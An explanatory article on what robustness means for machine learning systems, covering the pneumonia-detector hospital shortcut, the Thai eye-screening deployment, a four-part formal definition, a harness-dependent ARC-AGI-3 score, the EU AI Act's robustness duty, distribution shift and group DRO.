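# Robustness of AI systems: what it means, how it differs from capability, and the case for funding it

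## Why a good test score does not settle how an AI system will behave

An AI system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when conditions change, when someone chooses inputs to make it fail, or, in a wider use of the word, when the objective its designers gave it is slightly wrong. Most recent AI comes out of machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Aircraft engineers can validate a control system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but nobody can yet give a similar guarantee for a modern machine learning system, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an overview of AI safety. Developers mostly have a test score instead of such a guarantee.

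### How a system learns and how developers test it

A model is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. Its training data are the examples it learns from, which in the simplest case are inputs paired with correct answers. The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given the correct answer. For example, it could be zero for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Training changes the adjustable numbers a little at a time to reduce the average loss over the training data.

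Choosing a loss function involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. A Columbia University lecture gives the example of a spam filter. Junk in the inbox is a mild annoyance, while a real message in the spam folder can be serious, but a zero-or-one loss counts both errors equally. A developer who cares about the difference has to write a loss that penalizes losing a real message more heavily.

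A model with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, and a low loss on them is then weak evidence that it will do well on others. So developers hold some data back. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the usual three-way split. Developers use the training data to fit individual models, and the validation data to choose settings that the training algorithm does not, such as the size of each adjustment. They keep the test data out of the process until the end, then use the average loss on them to estimate how the model will do on new examples.

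A benchmark is a test that many developers share, together with a rule for scoring. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Developers may use the training set however they like, and their models are then ranked by their results on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. Hardt also describes the long-standing complaints that researchers may, over the years, fit their models to quirks of the benchmark, and that results transfer badly to the world outside for many reasons.

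Some systems learn without being given correct answers. In reinforcement learning, developers score what the system does with a number called a reward, and training changes the system so that it gets more reward. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A language model learns to predict text, piece by piece, from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further with rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, such as a language model that can run programs, read the output and decide what to do next. Developers test agents on tasks instead of single images, and the score is often the share of tasks completed, which is still an average over a sample that somebody chose.

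### What the average assumes

The quantity that a test score estimates is the expected risk:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer for that input, and f(x) is the model's output. L is the loss, which compares the output with the correct answer and returns one number. E is the expectation, which is the average over all pairs of x and y, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The result, R(f), is the model's risk, and lower is better. With the zero-or-one loss, the risk is the error rate.

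The important part of this formula is the distribution that E averages over, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs and correct answers occur in a given setting. Nobody knows that distribution in full. The tester has a sample of n pairs from it, and the test score is the plain average of the loss over those pairs. As n grows, this average approaches R(f) quickly enough to be useful. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

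All of this assumes that test data and deployment data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. Rosasco acknowledges in *Statistical learning theory*, a set of slides for an MIT course, that real data hardly ever meet this condition, but adds that the theory has proved useful anyway. According to the slides, theorists can relax independence without changing much, but they need substantially different frameworks if they give up identical distribution.

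An introductory textbook from Princeton gives the example of a formula fitted to data on the town's residents. There is no reason to expect the formula to hold in Timbuktu, or for Princeton residents taller than seven feet. The risk R(f) is a system's average loss, with each case weighted by its probability. The user cares about R(f) with the weights of the place where the system will work, but the tester has measured it with the weights of the place where the data came from. A larger test set reduces sampling error but not this gap. The assumption that the two sets of weights match is even harder to satisfy for agents, because an agent's own actions help determine what it encounters next.

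An average score also doesn't show which inputs a model fails on, even if the system meets the same kinds of inputs in use as in testing. A model that fails on one input in a hundred gets the same score whether its failures are scattered at random, concentrated in one group of patients, or on inputs that an attacker could easily find.

### A pneumonia detector and the hospitals it could recognise

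Two medical cases have become standard examples of the gap between test scores and behavior, and Freiesleben and Grote open their paper with both. The cases date from 2018 and 2020, which is old for this field, and they are not evidence about the accuracy of current systems. They are useful because they show the gap in plain numbers.

The older case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained the same type of image-recognising network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on the two together, then tested each version on held-out images from its own hospitals and on images from elsewhere.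 Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images. When the threshold was set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model raised a false alarm on about 29% of the pneumonia-free images from the training hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

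Even the 0.931 was odd, because when Zech and colleagues scored the same model on each hospital separately, it got only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A model can score higher on the pooled images than on either hospital's because pneumonia was so unevenly spread, with 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images labelled as pneumonia against 1.2% of the NIH images. In nearly three-quarters of random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, drawn from the pooled collection, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a simple rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

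A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. These results show only that the information was available. To test whether pneumonia detectors used it, Zech and colleagues built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every collection, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

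| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the best test score performed worst in Indiana, where the model with the worst test score performed best. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this reversal, because every figure comes from images the networks had not trained on.

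The study has weaknesses. Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures have wide margins of error (0.745 to 0.885 for the estimate of 0.815). Networks trained on a single hospital's images did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, and performance at the original hospital was significantly better in only three of five comparisons. The labels also differed, since Mount Sinai images counted as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The five engineered collections provide the strongest evidence, because they differed only in how the cases were divided.

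### An eye-disease system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google Health's deep learning system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

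*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how the system worked in eleven clinics. Over eight months, the researchers watched nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them, while a parallel study measured accuracy. The system had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to reject any image below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also slowed screening, because the system sent each image away for processing. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

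The team changed the procedure during the study. Instead of automatically referring patients whose images were ungradable, it had eye specialists review those images alongside the patients' records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system still read eyes accurately outside the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7% accurate and the specialists who checked the same images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that chance could explain. The system also caught more of the true cases, 91.4% against 84.8%. Google has since used its eye-disease system to screen over 200,000 patients in several countries, according to Google's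 *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

The accuracy held up, but too few people got an answer. Suppose a system rejects one image in five and is right on 90% of those it accepts. It gives a correct reading for 72 of every 100 images. Both 90% and 72% accurately describe its performance, so anyone judging whether it is robust has to decide which figure should stay stable.

### Where the failures come from

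Language models still have this problem. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but with less than 35% accuracy when people described the scenarios to them in conversation. As in the X-ray study, the inputs in use differed from those in the test, which is one way a system can fail without anyone trying to make it fail.

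A good test score also doesn't show how a system will behave when someone is trying to make it fail. An adversary who wants a false result will search for or create an input that produces one. A failure so rare that it barely lowers the average score can then happen every time, because the adversary decides what the system receives.

The remaining source of failure is a wrong objective. Even when conditions haven't changed and no one is attacking the system, it can do badly because the loss or reward leaves out something its designers wanted. For example, if the developers of an eye-screening system count errors only on the images it accepts, the score leaves out patients whose journeys were wasted because their images were rejected, and a stricter quality threshold may even improve the score. CSET classes such problems as specification, a category separate from robustness, but the broader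 use of "robustness" includes them.

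## What it means to call a system robust

Calling the Thai eye-disease system "robust" does not specify which of its figures should stay stable. Freiesleben and Grote noticed that the term is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks, and that researchers either use it for one narrow technical property or leave it undefined. They propose treating robustness as a relation in which one thing stays stable while another changes, within stated limits.

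### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The target is whatever has to stay stable. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the target is usually its accuracy in use, but it can also be a single prediction or the explanation that separate software gives for a prediction.

The modifier is what changes, such as the mix of patients, the scanner or the amount of training data. It must come before the target in the chain of steps from framing the task to using the finished model, because otherwise changing it could not affect the target.

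A claim of robustness also needs a domain, the range of changes to the modifier that count, because few targets stay stable under every possible change. It needs a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move, because few uses require perfect stability. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

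In symbols, the target is robust to the modifier if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here T is the target, M is the modifier, D is the domain and α is the tolerance. The first T is the target before any change, T | do(M = m) is the target after someone sets the modifier to m, and d is the distance between them. The condition must hold for every m in D, so it fails if even one value of m moves the target further than α allows.

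The do-operator, written do(M = m), comes from the mathematical study of causes. It means that someone sets M to m, rather than finding cases where M already equals m. The difference matters when other things vary along with the modifier. Suppose the modifier is the make of scanner, and a hospital with a different make also has older patients. Comparing accuracy at the two hospitals would mix the effect of the scanner with the effect of age. With the do-operator, the same patients go through the other scanner. If the modifier is the whole hospital, including its patients and equipment, then moving the classifier there is the intervention, and the tester can compare the two accuracies directly.

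The definition requires only that the target would stay stable if somebody carried out these interventions, even if nobody ever does. This is reasonable, since a bridge can be strong enough for an earthquake that never comes. But testers can only sample the domain unless it is small enough to check completely or a mathematical proof covers all of it. Passing every sampled test makes the claim of robustness more believable without proving it, whereas one failure refutes it.

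### One classifier, two verdicts

In a hypothetical example, developers trained a scan-reading classifier at one hospital, then tested it at three others. They will accept a change in accuracy of up to five percentage points.

| Hospital | Accuracy | Distance from home accuracy | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 94% | | |
| A | 92% | 2 points | Yes |
| B | 91% | 3 points | Yes |
| C | 78% | 16 points | No |

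The same classifier is robust if the domain is hospitals A and B, but not if the domain also includes hospital C. A seller who advertised it as "robust across hospitals" would be leaving out what hospital C needs to know, which is that the claim holds only for A and B.

Whether the classifier counts as robust also depends on the choice of distance. The classifier is wrong on 6% of scans at home, 8% at A and 9% at B. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points at A and three at B, but errors rise by a third at A and by half at B. A developer who tolerated at most a quarter more errors would have to call the classifier fragile at all three hospitals.

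Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain "up to the user", who should ask which changes might occur and what worst case needs a guarantee. They say the tolerance also depends on the application. This is hard to avoid, but it means that a robustness claim depends on who the user is. The company that sells a classifier, the hospital that buys it and the patient in the scanner may each want a different domain, and only the company is likely to have run the tests. The company could also choose the domain after seeing the results so that C falls outside it, and nothing in the formula prevents this. A reader of a robustness claim can reasonably ask whether the developer fixed the domain and tolerance before testing.

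No useful classifier could be robust across a domain that includes everything. For any classifier, one can describe a world in which its answer to every input is wrong. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Freiesleben and Grote cite, extend this point to learning in general by showing that a method that does well on some distributions has to do badly on others. Most of the worlds in which a classifier would fail are absurd, so the theorems don't rule out a scan reader that works in every hospital in Europe.

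### Stable and still bad

Suppose that 40% of the patients at each of the four hospitals have the disease, and that a second classifier ignores the scan and always answers "healthy". It is right 60% of the time at every hospital, so the distance is zero at A, B and C, and it is robust at any tolerance, even zero. The first classifier is not robust at a tolerance of five points, even though its lowest accuracy, 78%, is far above the second classifier's 60%.

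Freiesleben and Grote partly address this. They consider robustness relative to the model's initial state, and write that analyzing it is only meaningful once the model does well enough on ordinary test data. This is sensible advice, but the formula doesn't include that condition, so anyone who applies the formula alone will rate a useless classifier above a useful one.

The simplest fix is to treat stability and adequate worst-case performance as separate requirements. Stability limits how far the target may move from its starting value. Adequate worst-case performance requires the target to stay at or above a floor everywhere in the domain. Work on adversarial inputs uses a closely related measure, the worst-case loss. With a floor of 75%, the scan reader passes at all three hospitals and the always-healthy classifier fails, but with a floor of 85%, both fail.

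Which requirement matters more depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between the two classifiers needs the floor, which is the lowest score each one gets. Stability, meaning a small drop in score, is more useful to someone who has only the home test score and wants to know how far to trust it elsewhere. A system can meet either requirement without the other, so it would help if people who call a system robust reported both the size of the drop and the lowest score.

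Sometimes stability is a fault. Some software produces a heat map of the image regions that a model supposedly relied on. Freiesleben and Grote mention the finding that such maps can stay much the same when the model changes. The maps are then robust to the choice of model, but an explanation of a model ought to change when the model does.

### Is robustness just another name for something else?

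Generalization is the concept closest to robustness. Strictly, it means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, which is what an ordinary test score estimates. Freiesleben and Grote call it necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The drop at hospital C shows that it isn't sufficient. "Necessary" is harder to defend, because the always-healthy classifier learned nothing and still meets their definition of robustness. Their claim works better as a statement about when robustness is worth studying.

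Many researchers use "out-of-distribution generalization" to mean good performance on data from a different distribution, which sounds much like robustness. Freiesleben and Grote prefer "robustness" for three reasons. "Out-of-distribution generalization" has no agreed conditions for success, such as which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. It also concerns only performance, while robustness can apply to explanations as well, and it lacks the causal element. The first reason seems the weakest, because anyone can specify the distributions and the permitted drop when using "out-of-distribution generalization", and "robustness" had the same gap until Freiesleben and Grote filled it. The breadth of the concept is a better reason to keep the term "robustness".

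Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the region the training data cover. Researchers disagree about where that region ends, since one can count only the data points or draw various shapes around them. On Freiesleben and Grote's account, extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, whereas robustness also covers changes in that relation. For example, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clearer signs of COVID-19 in 2020 than at the end of 2022. They conclude that extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness. Even that claim may be too strong, because by their own description an input can lie outside the region and still come from the training distribution if the sample missed it. In that case no modifier has changed, unless one counts sampling as a modifier.

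Robustness differs from uncertainty estimation, which means working out how unsure one should be about an output or a performance figure. An uncertainty estimate weights each possible state of the modifier by how likely it is. The robustness formula treats every state inside the domain alike and ignores everything outside it. It also gives a yes or no answer, whereas an uncertainty estimate gives an amount.

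The four hospitals show why the weighting matters. Suppose that outside the home hospital 45% of scans come from A, 45% from B and 10% from C. The expected drop in accuracy is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.10 × 16, or 3.85 points, which is within the tolerance of five. The classifier is still not robust over the three hospitals, because the drop at C exceeds the tolerance. A company might be content with the expected drop, but a patient at C shouldn't be, because accuracy there falls by 16 points.

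Likelihood still matters in Freiesleben and Grote's account when the user picks a domain, because one of their guiding questions is which changes might occur. Researchers also don't always judge robustness by the worst case or give a yes-or-no verdict. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) includes a score that divides accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy, then averages the results over all the changes tested. The scan reader gets 0.98 at A, 0.97 at B and 0.83 at C. Its average of 0.93 looks respectable despite the problem at C, and the always-healthy classifier gets a perfect 1.

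The comparison with reliability is the least settled. Freiesleben and Grote use the word loosely, describing a robust coffee machine as "generally reliable", and leave its exact relation to robustness for later work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields where failure is dangerous, such as nuclear power, and treats robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. Consistency means that repeated runs under identical conditions give similar results. Predictability concerns whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Robustness means that the system degrades gracefully, rather than failing abruptly, when conditions depart from the normal ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, uses the same division and gives examples of such departures for agents, such as a reworded instruction, a change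 of formatting or a tool that stops working.

On this view, an agent can be robust and still unreliable, perhaps because it gives no warning before it fails. But what counts as robustness depends on the choice of modifier. Many AI systems draw random numbers as they work, and if those numbers are the modifier, consistency becomes a kind of robustness. The four-part formula can't, however, distinguish graceful from abrupt failure. If the tolerance is five points, a drop of six and a drop of sixty count as the same failure.

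### Narrower and older definitions

In 1990, long before machine learning became common, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a glossary of software terms that defined robustness as the degree to which a system or component can function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Robustness in this sense is a matter of degree, but "correctly" is an absolute standard, so a program that performs equally badly everywhere isn't robust. The definition suits a payroll program, whose designers can write down what it should do when someone enters a negative number of hours. It fits a learned classifier like the scan reader less well, because the scan reader is wrong on 6% of scans even under the best conditions, and the scans from hospital C are valid inputs.

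Ben Braiek and Khomh start from Freiesleben and Grote's account but narrow it to a model's capacity to keep "stable predictive performance" when its input data change. Like Freiesleben and Grote, they also specify a domain and a tolerance. Their definition covers most of what engineers test, but it excludes explanations as targets and the training process as a modifier. It also treats only a loss of performance as a violation. Under the original formula, a classifier that unexpectedly scored 100% at some hospital would violate the tolerance of five points, because d measures distance in either direction. Few people would call that a failure of robustness, so the narrower definition is better on this point.

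A technical report on neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC is at the other extreme. It defines a system as robust only if its performance holds up "under any circumstances", according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). Taken literally, this definition requires the unlimited domain that the no-free-lunch argument rules out.

### A test score that moved with the test software

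The modifier can be part of the test setup itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

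With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI, which developed the model, designed for the model. These features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". At the same setting, the gaps are these:

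| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |

If the target is the score, the modifier is the harness, and the domain is these two harnesses, the score is not robust at any tolerance a tester would plausibly choose. A tester can also keep the harness fixed and make reasoning effort the modifier. Across the six effort settings, scores with the Provider Adapter ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so they were stable within five points. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Whether Astra's score is robust to reasoning effort therefore depends on the harness.

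This case also shows that if only losses count against robustness, as they do for Ben Braiek and Khomh, the result depends heavily on the baseline. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter doesn't lower the score, so the score counts as robust, but switching the other way makes it collapse.

One could object that the harness is part of the system, and that ARC Prize compared two different systems instead of changing the conditions for one. That is probably the right view for someone buying a finished product. ARC Prize keeps both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the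 most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same kind of jump for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

### Robustness as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires robustness in systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use in hiring or credit assessment. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup plans are one way to achieve this resilience. The article covers adversarial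 inputs separately, under cybersecurity, whereas most machine learning researchers count resistance to them as part of robustness.

Article 15 supplies little of the four-part definition beyond a rough list of modifiers. It names no measure that has to stay stable, and it uses "appropriate" and "as possible" instead of stating a tolerance. Tamponi and colleagues make this criticism in detail and want providers to state what has to stay stable and against which changes. They use two systems that detect disease in medical images to show how far the answers can differ. Researchers tested a system for kidney cancer with six kinds of adversarial attack, and a system for signs of tuberculosis by training it on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and trying it on American ones. A provider would learn little from either test about the risk that the other examined. *Robustness and Cybersecurity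 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Some of the vagueness is defensible. A single law that covers hiring software and medical devices can't set one tolerance for both, and Freiesleben and Grote would agree that it shouldn't. Recital 74 of the Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, ties the appropriate level to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The lawmakers left the details to technical standards. The stronger complaint is that those standards are late and, as far as Tamponi and colleagues could tell in 2025, too general. They found that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was the technical report containing the phrase "under any circumstances". They propose a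 common core of standards with more specific ones for each field, plus a shared collection of recommended tests that providers can add to.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, cites the late standards among its reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

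## Robustness to changed conditions

The hypothetical scan reader lost 16 points of accuracy at hospital C, but we can't tell from that number what was different there. The patients may have been younger, the disease may have been rarer, or the doctors may have used different criteria to diagnose it. Each cause needs a different fix.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind a system's training data and the one it meets in use. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, a set of lecture notes, writes the two risks side by side:

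E over D of L(f(x), y)  vs.  E over D′ of L(f(x), y)

Training lowers the average over D, and users get the average over D′.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The probability of meeting an input x together with its correct answer y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is once the input is known. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is once the answer is known. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, by Kouw and Loog (2018), covers three simple kinds of shift, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) defines them in terms of these probabilities.

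In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure is moved from a hospital with mostly older patients to one with mostly younger ones. A 40-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both places, but the second hospital sees far more 40-year-olds.

In label shift, also called prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In the X-ray study, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Suppose sick and healthy lungs look the same at both hospitals, and a detector catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images. At Mount Sinai's rate, about 82% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 10% at NIH's rate.

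In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, Freiesleben and Grote discuss how the value of COVID-19 symptoms as evidence changes.

The kind of shift depends on what the model receives as input. Kouw and Loog describe a system trained on older patients that treats a certain blood pressure as normal, even though it would signal a risk in a younger person. If age is among the inputs, applying the system to younger patients produces a covariate shift. Without age as an input, it produces a concept shift, because the same blood pressure now indicates a different risk. Adding one measurement can therefore replace a concept shift with a covariate shift, which is easier to handle.

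Subgroup shift fits less neatly into the factors. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat the whole population as a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution:

P(x, y) = Σ q(g) P_g(x, y)

Here q(g) is the share of group g. In subgroup shift, the shares change while each P_g stays the same, as when a filter for abusive comments moves to a website where more comments mention a religious minority. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from shifts where the new data come from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. For example, a new hospital can bring different patients, scanners and diagnostic habits at once.

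### The average and the worst group

Suppose a model is 98% accurate on one group and 70% accurate on another, and the first group makes up 95% of the test data. Its overall accuracy on the test is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70, or 96.6%. If the same model is used where the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70, or 84%. Overall accuracy falls by 12.6 points even though accuracy within each group is unchanged, and it was already only 70% for the second group in the original test.

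The accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the two group accuracies, so no mix can push it below 70%. The worst possible mix contains only the second group. A developer who doesn't know the future mix can therefore train against the worst-group risk, which is the highest average loss on any one group. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), whose general formula is

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E over Q of ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ]

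Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and ℓ for the loss. 𝒬 is the set of distributions that the developer wants to guard against. The inner part finds the distribution in 𝒬 on which the model does worst, and the outer part picks the model for which that worst result is least bad. If 𝒬 contains every mix of the known groups, the inner part reduces to the loss on the worst group:

min over θ of [ max over g of E over P_g of ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ]

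𝒬 plays the same role as the domain in the four-part definition of robustness and is just as hard to choose. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) warn that a very broad 𝒬 produces overly pessimistic models, because training then prepares them for distributions that will never occur.

They tested the group version on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The plain method helped less than expected because the networks were large enough to classify every training image correctly. The training loss was therefore close to zero on every group, and the largest group loss could hardly be reduced further. The method worked much better when they kept the networks from fitting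 the training data perfectly, for instance by stopping training early.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to the end | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, run to the end | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Compared with ordinary training run to the end, the method in the last row has average accuracy about four points lower and worst-group accuracy 26 points higher. That is a good trade for most purposes, but the method requires labeling the background of every training image and protects only the groups that its users thought to define.

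### Cues that stop working

A network that classifies birds partly by their backgrounds can reach 97.3% accuracy on average but 60% on one group. Relying on the background is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change.

Ordinary training can produce a classifier that fails when conditions change, because training favours any rule that lowers the average loss. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, detecting grass lowers the loss almost as well as detecting cows, and it may be easier to learn. Test photographs held back from the same collection also show cows on grass, so the test score is high, but the classifier then misclassifies a photograph of a cow on a beach. A classifier can also detect animals that aren't there,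 as when one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why the ordinary test can't detect this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A network using any of the three would pass a test on similar images. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, so more training on them could not have taught it. A different design would have helped, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an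 image, can't take this shortcut.

Animals do this too. Rats once seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, which puzzled researchers because rats see color poorly. The rats were actually telling the paints apart by smell.

Models can also learn shortcuts from text. One standard task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the training examples often used words such as "never" or "nothing" for contradictions, so a model can treat these words as a sign of contradiction. The language model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on such examples was right 82.5% of the time on average, but only 65.7% of the time on the group of examples where it did worst.

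The pneumonia detectors' use of hospital identity is one example of poor robustness to changed conditions, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar problem. Its models did well on new X-rays from their own dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but models trained on one also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. They interpret the drop as a sign of shortcuts, which is plausible, but a drop alone is weak evidence because the new images might simply be harder. The engineered collections in the pneumonia study were a better test.

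### Three benchmarks from 2019 and 2020

Between 2019 and 2020, researchers published three benchmarks that shaped how the field measures distribution shift. The networks they tested are now old, so the scores don't indicate how accurate a system released in 2026 would be. The benchmark designs remain more useful, and each isolates a different problem.

Two of the three start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers have long competed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged its photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each came in five strengths, which makes 75 versions, and the rules told researchers not to train on them. The result is ImageNet-C. Since fog hides more than a change of brightness does, a raw error rate would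 mostly reflect the difficulty of the corruption. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential early network:

CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c)] / [sum over s of E_AlexNet(s, c)]

E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at strength s. The mean corruption error is the average CE over all 15 corruptions, and is 100 for AlexNet by construction. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. Its CE was lowest for brightness, at 57, and highest for frosted-glass blur, at 89.

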